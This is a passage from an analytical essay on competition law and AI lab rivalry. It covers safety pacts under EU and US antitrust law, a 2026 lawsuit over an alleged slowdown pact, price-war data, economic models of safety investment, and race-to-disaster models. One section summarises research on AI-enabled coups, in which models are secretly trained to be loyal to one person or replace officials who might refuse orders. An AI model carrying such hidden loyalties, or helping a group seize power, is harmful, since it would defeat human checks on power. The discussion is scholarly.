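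Under a separate line of cases, some agreements fall outside the ban and so don't need the exemption. The first, in 2002, involved a Dutch lawyer named Wouters, who wanted to go into partnership with accountants. The Dutch bar forbade such partnerships, and the EU's highest court upheld the rule even though it restricted competition. The bar could reasonably think that sharing a firm with accountants would endanger the independence and secrecy that clients need from their lawyers. In 2006 the court applied the same reasoning to rules against doping in sport. In these cases, the court asks whether the restriction serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than that aim requires.

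A safety defence can still fail this test. In 2014 the same court considered Italian rules that set minimum charges for road haulage. Supporters said that hauliers who earned too little would skip repairs and drive for too long, an argument very close to the American engineers' about low bids. The judges found that nobody had shown a connection between minimum charges and safer roads, and noted that Italy already had rules on speed and driving hours. The hauliers' defence failed for lack of evidence, whereas the engineers were never allowed to present theirs.

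The Wouters cases offer labs only limited protection. In its 2023 ruling on football's proposed Super League, the court said that they don't protect agreements whose object is to restrict competition. An industry rule that every lab must test its models before release might still be protected. An agreement to develop more slowly would probably have to meet the four conditions of Article 101(3).

### What labs may agree on in the United States

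Much of what labs might do together carries fairly little legal risk, even under American law. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, which did not restrict anyone's sales. Felstead's 2025 paper lists other ways to cooperate, such as reporting accidents to one another, sharing ways to make models behave as intended and pooling chips for safety work. The legal risk begins when labs agree on what they will sell, to whom, at what price or how soon.

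The paper gives the example of two labs that agree never to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that they can pay for more safety research. A court could condemn this agreement per se, however well the labs spent the money. The same rule applies to market allocation, in which rivals divide customers, regions or products between them. Suppose one lab agreed to build models only for biology and another only for cybersecurity, so that each could master the dangers of its field. Customers in both fields would lose a choice, and the Topco case suggests that a court would condemn the agreement despite the labs' good intentions.

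Whether information sharing is legal depends more on what the labs share. A lab that shares a method for catching a deceptive model reveals little about its plans, but if it shares a list of its future training runs and release dates, its rivals learn when they can compete less hard. Courts usually judge an exchange of information under the rule of reason, but they may also treat it as evidence of a secret agreement. This complicates a pause, because each lab would need to know roughly how much computing power the others were using before it could trust that they had stopped.

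A pause is the most serious case because it takes the form of a limit on output. Felstead analyses a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, in which testers examine new models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, other developers stop work on similar models, and all of them resume only after meeting set safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett described four versions, and the legal risk varies greatly between them.

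| Version | What binds the labs | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing except public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the labs | Considerable, and possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts between each lab and one auditor | In between, with an arguable case for the rule of reason |
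| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None, because the labs are obeying the law |

Contracts with a mutual auditor would together function much like a shared restraint, even though no lab promises anything to another, because one lab's failed test would stop the others from working on similar models. Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests could make an argument for the rule of reason plausible, by analogy with industries that need some cooperation to have a product at all. The analogy is strained, because labs already sell models without a pact.

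OpenAI's charter raises a similar problem. The company promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AI at the level of human ability before OpenAI did. OpenAI could decide by itself to stop competing, but assisting the rival would presumably need the rival's consent, and the two companies might then have an unlawful agreement to limit output. A court's view would depend on details that the charter leaves open.

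In the 2026 article, Felstead describes how the law makes it hard to design an effective pause. A lab that stops alone only lets another take the lead, so an effective pause needs firm commitments, notices to the other labs, ways to check that everyone has stopped, and consequences for cheating. Each of these is also evidence of an agreement and its terms, so the legally safest pause is the one least likely to work. Even labs that expected to win in court might not try, because they could face years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by individual states that needn't follow federal policy.

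### Buist v. Anthropic

The lawsuit Felstead had warned about came within three months. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They claim that the companies agreed to slow the development of their models and so gave subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

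The case relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July 2026 statement, signed by senior staff at several labs, that described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They allege that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

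Amodei's caution has become part of the case against him. He had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow government waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to Stan, the plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. This seems harsh on Amodei, since a company that asks whether something is legal may only want to obey the law. If courts accepted the plaintiffs' inference, careful labs would stop asking whether their plans are legal.

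In their complaint, the plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to a lab that slows down by itself for the sake of safety, or to labs that ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They also don't allege that the labs' fears are fake, which makes the case similar to that of the engineers, where sincerity was no defence. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, adds an argument about results, warning that AI could kill everyone if private deals between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

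Proving that an agreement exists may be difficult. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and that similar behavior by rivals isn't enough because each may have its own reasons. Lehane's confirmation of joint work helps the plaintiffs. But the labs could have spent those weeks discussing safety tests, and praising a rival's essay is different from promising to hold back a model. If they agreed only to ask the government for rules, American law generally protects them, even when the rules would reduce competition.

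The plaintiffs must also show harm. They sued six days after the essay appeared, which left little time for any slowdown to affect their subscriptions, though they allege that the coordination began months earlier. To win damages, they would need to estimate how good the models would otherwise have become and what the difference was worth to a subscriber. They also want an injunction, which would be easier to justify because a threat of harm can be enough.

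The case was still at an early stage on 3 October. According to an update that day to Levine's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (2026), the court had not yet certified a class, the step that would let the four subscribers sue on behalf of the others.

### The dispute over an exemption

Stevens told industries that thought themselves special to go to Congress, and people on several sides of the AI debate have done so. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the draft of the annual defence bill before Amodei's essay. In August, Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, supported a bill meant to stop competition law from deterring legitimate work on AI security.

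Supporters of such bills worry mainly that the fear of lawsuits keeps labs from making good agreements. A safe harbour would protect labs that met certain conditions from lawsuits, or at least from the worst of them. Congress passed a similar law in 1984 and later widened it. Companies that notify the government of a joint research project under that law face the rule of reason and ordinary rather than triple damages. This could help labs that want to develop safety tests together. It would do little for labs that agree to pause their work, because Congress wrote the law to help rivals do more research.

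Clearer guidance might be enough for the milder kinds of cooperation. In 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce competition law, withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between rivals. They opened a joint inquiry into replacing them in February 2026, and Felstead reports that several responses asked for protection for labs that work together on safety. The agencies could use new guidelines to explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason, but this couldn't stop private plaintiffs like the four in *Buist* from suing.

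Others think the labs need no new permission. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether an agreement to slow the release of new abilities was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection. The answer probably depends on the activity. Joint testing already seems legally safe enough, but a binding agreement to slow down would need a statute.

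The Trump administration has been hostile to AI companies' requests for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He said such companies were asking for barriers against new rivals, though *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the same complaint, using "moat" to mean a company's lasting advantage. It describes the request as a broad exemption, but Amodei's essay asked for a narrow waiver, and the objection is much stronger against a broad exemption.

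People outside the administration share this suspicion. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

Labs could profit from a false alarm in two ways. They could support safety rules that cost every developer the same large sum, which a large lab would hardly notice and a start-up couldn't pay. Or they could slow down together and save money, because each now spends heavily on new models mainly to keep up with the others. But a slowdown that bound only the leaders wouldn't protect them well from smaller rivals, who could use the time to catch up. Ferguson's objection therefore applies best to rules that newcomers must also obey, and the cartel objection applies best to a pact among the leaders.

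American companies have used safety rules against rivals before. Around 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring faced competition from cheaper plastic pipe, which needed approval in a fire-safety code that many cities and states adopted as law. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic at its annual meeting. Plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury later found the largest steel producer liable, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1988. But the jury also found that the company had acted at least partly because it genuinely believed plastic pipe was unsafe.

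The leaders of an AI lab may sincerely fear a disaster and also see that a slowdown would suit their business, and a court or regulator could not easily separate the two motives. It makes more sense to judge an exemption from competition law by what it would let the labs do, including whether they could discuss prices or shut out newcomers, than by its supporters' sincerity.

Even a narrow exemption can go wrong in practice. In 1994 Congress let colleges agree on common principles for calculating financial aid, as long as they admitted students regardless of their ability to pay. In 2022 former students sued more than a dozen leading universities, alleging that some had favoured rich applicants and that the group had therefore lost its protection. Many of the universities settled without admitting wrongdoing. Congress let the exemption expire in 2022.

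## The view that rivalry gives better products, safer products and a check on dominant labs

Judges can take the benefits of competition for granted because lawmakers have already decided that competition is beneficial, but someone who values it only as a means has to show that it produces those benefits. Supporters of rivalry among AI labs claim that it makes models cheaper, better and safer to use, and stops any one lab from gaining too much power. Of these benefits, lower prices have the strongest evidence.

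### Cheaper models

If a lab charges well above its costs, a rival can undercut it. A lab with rivals also has to keep improving, or its customers will leave for a better model. A lab without rivals has less reason to improve, because many buyers of its new product would otherwise have bought its old one, a point the economist Kenneth Arrow made about monopolists in 1962.

AI models have become much cheaper to use. Developers usually pay for them by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word. In 2020 OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens of input to GPT-3. By February 2025 Google charged ten cents for the same amount of input to a far more capable model, a 600-fold fall that Du (2026) traces in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that the price of using a model roughly as good as GPT-4 fell about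 a thousandfold in two years.

Prices per token overstate the saving, because many newer models use more tokens to reason at length before they answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the cost of running a whole test, multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price anyone charged for them. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year. On a test of graduate-level science, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

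Much of this would have happened without competition, because chips improved and researchers found ways to get the same answer with less computing. Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models to separate the causes. Anyone with the right chips can sell access to an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it, and a fall in that price should mostly reflect better technology. If prices in the whole market fall faster, the difference may come from shrinking profit margins. The table applies this reasoning to their estimates for the best-value models. The factors in each column multiply to give the total.

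| Yearly fall in the cost of a given score | Graduate-level science | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Better methods | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Remainder, possibly due to competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Total | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, competition would account for less than a tenth of the fall in science and over a third in mathematics. Both figures are very uncertain. In mathematics, the fall could plausibly be anywhere from 5-fold to 26-fold for the whole market and from 2-fold to 11-fold for open-weight models. Because these ranges overlap, the contribution of shrinking margins could be zero.

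But competition also affects how much of a technical saving reaches the buyer. In Cournot's model with a straight-line demand curve, a single lab whose costs fall by a dollar lowers its price by 50 cents, while five equal labs whose costs all fall by a dollar lower theirs by 83 cents. Labs also look for cheaper methods partly because their rivals have found some. So when a fall in prices is broken down into hardware, methods and margins, the savings counted as technology include some that competition helped to produce or pass on.

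Du gives competition a larger role. Du looks for a change of trend in about 60 prices, finds the sharpest one in May 2024, when DeepSeek began selling a model at 14 cents per million tokens, and concludes that competition then replaced technology as the main force driving prices. The inference is weak because OpenAI released GPT-4o in the same month. It matched GPT-4 at a sixth of its original price, which was partly a technical achievement. Du also tested many dates and selected the one with the strongest result, which makes a chance result look more significant than it is.

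Sudden cuts to the price of an existing model are better evidence, since technology seldom changes much within weeks. DeepSeek cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75% in late May 2026, according to *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (Global Times, 2026). On 26 June OpenAI announced a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, at $1 per million input tokens, and on 30 July it cut that price by 80%. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) notes that at the old price, Luna would have compared poorly with DeepSeek's model on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. OpenAI may have found some savings in those five weeks, but probably not enough to explain an 80% cut. More likely, it had been earning a large margin or decided to accept a loss.

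凤凰网's *中美AI大模型竞争加剧* (2026), a Chinese report on the price war, notes that OpenAI cut the price of its mid-range model by 20%, making it cheaper than Moonshot's Kimi K3, but left the price of its strongest model alone and raised the price of a faster version. The economic model in Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* predicts something similar. When a cheap open-source rival appears, the customers who most need quality stay with the leading lab, and the lab lowers its prices for customers in the middle, who might otherwise leave. Nolan's *What AI slowdown?* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other in September.

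The main objection is that these prices may not last. *Russell's Teapot* (Storm, 2026) treats the price war as one sign of an AI bubble and argues that key AI companies can't recover their rising costs. An industry insider told Global Times that DeepSeek's prices were close to the cost of the electricity alone, which would leave almost nothing for chips or research. If some labs fail, the survivors could raise their prices. Models people have already downloaded would limit the increase at first, but they would soon fall behind newer ones.

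Competition has also done less for people who always want the best model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of getting the highest score at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because each improvement took so much more computing. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as many tokens, that answer costs ten times as much. A small firm can now easily afford what the best models could do two years ago, but the newest abilities may be harder for it to afford than ever.

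### New entrants and loyal buyers

Much of the pressure on prices comes from newcomers. Demirer and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. During 2025, the number of organizations with models on it rose from 43 to 85, and the number of businesses that run models for others rose from 27 to 90. Almost all the newcomers made or ran open-weight models. Only ten companies sold closed models, and that number didn't change after April.

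This pattern fits Baumol's idea of free entry quite well for a business that rents chips and runs somebody else's model, because it can enter cheaply and leave without losing much. The idea fits a new frontier lab less well. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

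Open-weight models cost roughly 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. Their share of usage on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. If buyers cared only about scores and prices, nearly all of them would have switched to open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the tests may not capture real differences in quality, or that buyers may worry about privacy, customer support or an unfamiliar name.

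Buyers take up new models quickly but often stay with the same lab. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped at once, but *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found no obvious loss for DeepSeek or OpenAI. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash became very popular in the same month without visibly taking customers from anyone, which suggests that people found new uses for a cheap, fast model.

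Fradkin also found that popular apps used several models at once, which would make switching easy. Later data suggest that individual firms are less flexible. The share of Microsoft's cloud customers using more than one model rose from 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms still sent over 90% of their work to one model. An app pools users with different preferences, so it can use several models even if each user mostly relies on one.

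Estimates of how buyers respond to prices differ widely. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, compares different models and finds that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. That comparison mixes price with quality, since many cheaper models cost less because they are worse. Demirer and colleagues compare businesses selling access to the same model and find that a 10% price cut raises usage by slightly more than 10%.

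Even that response is surprisingly small when a buyer can get the identical model elsewhere. With a response of 11%, for example, a seller following the textbook rule for maximising profit would charge about eleven times its costs if customers never became more responsive. No business hosting a free model could do that for long. Most likely, buyers react slowly and competition works over months rather than days.

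Loyal customers may help innovation. Joseph Schumpeter argued in the 1940s that large profits pay for research and give companies a reason to do it, so perfect competition would leave them with too little money and incentive. Philippe Aghion and colleagues later found that, among British firms, innovation was highest at moderate levels of competition. Fradkin's data suggest that AI may be in that range, since a lab can earn money from customers who prefer its style even when it doesn't have the best model. The innovation argument therefore supports having several strong labs, but more competition would not always be better.

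### The race to the top

If customers want safe products, labs should compete to provide them. A bank choosing a model to answer its customers' questions will pay more for one that rarely invents a fee or reveals someone's balance. A lab that makes such a model gains business, and its rivals have to catch up.

Anthropic broadened this idea in 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety conditions for developing more capable models. If every lab adopted similar conditions, the first to solve its safety problems could move ahead first, so competition would push them all towards safety research. Anthropic called this a "race to the top". Dario Amodei has also used the phrase to describe labs copying each other's good practices. A lab that adopts one may impress customers and potential recruits, and make its rivals look careless until they do the same.

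One difficulty with this view is that buyers can't easily see how safe a model is. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that when buyers can't tell a good used car from a bad one, sellers of good cars can't get a fair price and may leave the market. Buyers of AI models have the same problem with rare errors. If a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 answers, a bank that tries it on 10,000 questions has about a 90% chance of seeing no such mistake. Labs therefore have more reason to fix the mistakes customers notice than the ones they don't.

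Newcomers may also face less pressure to be safe than established labs. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2025), in *Safety versus performance*, model a market in which a scandal hurts a famous company more than an unknown one. The newcomer can therefore concentrate on performance and needs less data to enter. This helps price competition, but it means entrants may win customers partly by being less careful.

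Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) proposes combining rivalry with rules. It warns that without an enforceable standard for every company, some will cut corners and leave society with the harm, in a "race to the bottom". It calls for government to supervise a minimum standard and help create a market that rewards companies for exceeding it. The proposal fits Akerlof's problem well if independent inspectors also grade the models, since the bank could then pay for a better grade without finding rare errors itself.

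Grades would do less to prevent harm to third parties, because the possible victims aren't choosing the model. Someone who writes advertisements may even find safeguards against biological weapons annoying when they make the model refuse a harmless request. A lab could still build such safeguards because its staff insist or it fears regulators and bad publicity, but the lab with the fewest restrictions may attract more customers.

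### Tsoy's model of safety investment

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine how competition affects spending on safety. One AI provider sells access to its AI model to several firms that compete for the same consumers. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies that lower their costs by using a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency then suffers damage to its reputation or pays a penalty. The analysis excludes catastrophic risk and covers only smaller errors that become rarer with more safety training.

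The provider and the agencies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and demand sets the prices.

Tsoy solves the problem backwards from the last step, because everybody looks ahead. An agency's cost of making one sale, before the access fee, is

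c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

The term a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b determines how expensive accidents are. The agency contributes k of safety data and the provider contributes n, which includes the model's initial safety. The exponent ρ is less than one because the provider's general data suit the agency's particular needs less well than the agency's own data do. The exponent β controls how quickly more data reduce accidents.

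An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from the others. It counts all of that as a gain, although part of it is merely a loss for its competitors. If the whole industry acted as one company, it would ignore profits that only moved from one agency to another, and it would spend less on safety. From Tsoy's formulas, an agency's incentive to cut its own costs exceeds the industry's by a factor of

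(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ),

where m is the number of agencies and γ, which lies between zero and one, measures how similar their services are. With five agencies and γ = 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If β is 1 and the agencies do at least some of the training themselves, each chatbot ends up with about 53% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit.

More competitors don't always mean more safety. With the same numbers, each of the five agencies ends up with about 17% less safety data than each of two agencies would. An agency in a crowded market makes fewer sales, so it gains less from making each one safer. Tsoy finds that making the agencies' services more alike can also reduce safety investment at first, before increasing it.

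The agencies are not necessarily spending too much, either. Tsoy's main measure of welfare includes consumers' gains from trade and companies' profits, but not the harm that accidents do to consumers. Even by that measure, the five agencies invest slightly less than the best amount. If their services were much more alike, they would invest more than that amount, but this might still be too little if the harm to consumers were included.

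The provider often invests less in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. Its training makes every agency's chatbot safer, but it receives only part of the benefit, through the fees it negotiates. Suppose it gets half of each agency's gain, charges a flat subscription on top of running costs, and ρ is 0.5. As long as the agencies also do some training, the provider uses a quarter of the safety data that would maximise joint profit. If it charges by the token, it uses less than a fifth, because a fee per token raises an agency's costs and loses it customers, so each dollar the provider collects costs the agency more than a dollar. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for more safety training, but they bargain separately, and any agency that paid extra would also be helping its competitors.

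Tsoy's result is encouraging for rivalry among the companies that buy from labs, but we can infer little from it about rivalry among the labs themselves, because the main model has only one lab. A second lab could raise or lower the first lab's investment in safety. Buyers could threaten to leave, which would reduce the first lab's share of the gains, and in Tsoy's model a provider with a smaller share never invests more and often invests less. But a safer AI model might also win customers from the second lab, which would give the first lab a reason to invest that a lone provider doesn't have.

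The result also depends on accidents costing the agencies money. If a chatbot harms a stranger who can't sue, and no newspaper reports it, the agency has no financial reason to prevent the harm. Tsoy shows that larger fines increase safety investment by making accidents more expensive, and that a minimum standard never reduces that investment. But rules that are too strict could lead firms to stop using the model or the provider to stop selling it. These findings support the combination Brookings recommends, at least for ordinary accidents.

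### How rivals limit a leading lab

Rivals limit the harm a leading lab can do by cutting off access to its models, as well as the prices it can charge. A business that has built its product on one lab's model may care more about access than price. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the paid direct access to its Claude models held by Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf responded by offering its users Google's Gemini at a discount. If Claude had been the only good coding model, Anthropic's decision might have ruined Windsurf.

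Competitors also make it harder for a lab to mislead the public. If there were only one frontier lab, outsiders would have nothing to compare its claims with, and almost everyone who understood its models would work for it. When there are several, experts at other labs can recognise a false claim, and an employee who objects to what a lab is doing can leave and still work in the field. But rivalry also gives labs a reason to keep their methods secret, so the public may learn more about what models can do and less about how labs make them.

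A government that relied on one lab for its army, hospitals and tax offices would find it difficult to punish that lab for breaking the law, and having several suppliers would strengthen its position. Labs may also oppose one another politically. Before the 2026 American elections, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that opposed strict state laws on AI, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supported regulation. A single lab would have faced no opponent with comparable money and expertise. But when all the labs want the same thing, having several of them gives no protection, and they may lobby more effectively together than one could alone.

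### The dispute over concentration

These checks work only if the rivals are independent, and competition agencies have doubted that they are. In April 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority described more than 90 interconnected partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It feared that companies with power over chips, cloud computing or popular products would use that power to control AI as well. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission raised similar concerns about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and about Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. They warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, make it expensive for a lab to change its cloud supplier, and give the cloud company sensitive information about the lab.

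Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, argues that antitrust agencies are trying to punish offences before anyone has committed them. Barnett sees the partnerships between large technology companies and AI labs as a sensible division of labour, in which the companies supply money and computing and the labs supply expertise. Labs usually have several partners, so no one partner can easily shut out the others' customers. The deals may even increase competition, because a new lab could hardly have paid for its chips without them. Barnett adds that leaders in digital markets often fall suddenly, as Nokia, BlackBerry and Palm did after the iPhone appeared.

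Events have mostly supported Barnett on the market for models. Du estimates that OpenAI's share fell from 65% in early 2023 to 34% in early 2026. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal labs score 2,000. Du's figure for the market fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over the same period. Du calls that "moderately concentrated", but it is above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 American merger guidelines, so American antitrust agencies could still be concerned.

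Microsoft's conduct also fits Barnett's argument. Despite its large investment in OpenAI, it later began selling Anthropic's models through its cloud service. In March 2025 the British authority closed its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI after deciding that Microsoft did not control the lab, so the merger rules didn't apply.

The agencies have a better case about the chips and cloud computing that labs need to buy. Falling model prices don't show that those markets are competitive, and Barnett's list of fallen giants is selective, since Google has led internet search and Microsoft has led desktop operating systems for more than two decades. Investments between rivals are also a reasonable worry. Google competes with Anthropic and has put billions of dollars into it. If Google owned a tenth of Anthropic (an invented figure), every $100 of profit it took from Anthropic would cost it $10 as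 a shareholder. That would discourage competition only slightly, but the effect grows with the stake. None of this proves harm, and it seems a better reason to watch the deals than to ban them.

### One leading project or several

The most serious argument for keeping several labs is about preventing people from seizing power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought observe that taking over a country has always required many people's help. Soldiers had to follow orders and officials had to keep the government running, so a coup could fail if enough of them refused. AI systems that could do their jobs might remove this protection.

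Using AI to seize power would be easier if there were only one leading lab. A head of state could use AI systems that obey nobody else to replace officers who might refuse orders. The head of a lab could secretly train its models to be loyal to him, then sell them to the army. A small group could keep the best models for itself and use them to plan a takeover and hack other people's computers. With several leading labs, a government could buy from more than one supplier and use one lab's models to inspect another's for hidden loyalties, and no group would have the most dangerous abilities to itself.

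Some people want the United States and its allies to combine their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, as they did with the atomic bomb in the Second World War. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson apply this reasoning to that proposal and tentatively oppose it, mainly because a single project would concentrate too much power. A government project would have some checks that a private monopoly lacks, such as courts and elected legislators. But a coup would try to overthrow those institutions, and they would depend on the project to learn what it could do.

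Competitors can restrain a leading lab only if they stay close behind it. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models are about four months behind the leading models overall, and six to seven months behind in hacking and other cyber abilities. If the relevant ability doubles every three months, a lab with a four-month lead is about two and a half times as capable as its nearest competitor. If AI sped up AI research so much that ability doubled every two weeks, the same lead would make the lab about 400 times as capable. Having five labs might then provide little protection, because the leader could soon be too far ahead for the others to catch up.

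People who prefer fewer projects start with security. A thief who copies a model's learned parameters gets most of what the lab spent billions of dollars to make. If five labs each had an independent 10% chance of losing their best model to spies in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 41%. A single project would be safer unless its own risk exceeded 41%. It could also concentrate the best guards, and Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that only a government-led project could keep out the spies of a hostile state. Hadshar and Davidson are less sure, because a single national project would be a more tempting target and might provoke China into trying much harder to steal its model.

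A single project could also slow down more easily. Its leaders could stop work for six months without persuading a competitor or worrying about the Sherman Act, and a long lead over foreign rivals would give them time to do so. Five labs would need an agreement to pause, and each might suspect the others of cheating. Combining the Western labs would not end the international race, though, so the project's leaders might still hurry if they thought China was close. If they hurried for any reason, no rival could offer the public a more careful alternative.

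Both sides could accept that the number of labs matters less after the first few. The danger of a seizure of power is a strong reason not to merge the frontier labs into one, but it does little to justify adding many more. A second lab of similar ability can expose or resist the first, and a third makes it harder for the other two to collude. A ninth or tenth adds very little protection of this kind, but it gives spies another target and is one more company that has to agree before everyone can slow down.

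## The view that rivalry fails where labs share the risk of disaster

Someone can welcome cheaper models, want several labs to keep one another in check, and still think competition makes the worst AI disasters more likely. A lab might lose control of a model that nobody could then shut down, or a terrorist might use its model to make a deadly virus. Either disaster would destroy the businesses of the lab's rivals too, however careful they had been.

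At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why companies that would all like to slow down might fail to do so.

Economists say rivalry fails here because each lab counts only part of the risk that its own speed adds, and because each hopes for the extra profit or market position it would gain by reaching an ability before its rivals. Suppose, with invented figures, that three labs are worth $300 billion each, and one can release a model a month early with a 1% chance of a disaster that would ruin all three. Its own expected loss is $3 billion, so it goes ahead if the early release would earn it $5 billion. But the expected loss for the three labs together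 is $9 billion. They are even worse off as a group if part of the $5 billion comes from customers who would otherwise have chosen the other two.

### The original race model

Most later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes that model as a game in which each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, and more safety makes a team slower. The fastest team wins, and its s is the chance that it avoids disaster. If it does, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0.

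Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by d, measured in the same units as safety. If the leader chooses safety s, its rival can overtake it by dropping to just below s − d, and victory would then be worth about s − d to the rival. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The rival therefore accepts second place only if

s − d ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ d/e.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If the teams hate losing so much that enmity is 1, the chance rises to 70%. If the teams are level, neither can maintain any safety.

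Armstrong and his colleagues also found that disaster can become more likely when teams know more about one another's abilities. A team that knows its rival is close behind also knows that being careful could lose it the race. But each team in this model chooses only once, so none can respond to what a rival does.

### Gan's hurdle for one more month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the uncounted risk and the prize. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it outperforms human scientists in every field. Three labs divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and research into more capable models. Safety always gets 5%, and each lab chooses a fixed share for capability research. A lab that chooses 50% gets through the period in 18 months.

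The danger grows as models become more capable and improve faster, and it shrinks as safety researchers learn more. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, though it also spends longer at that level.

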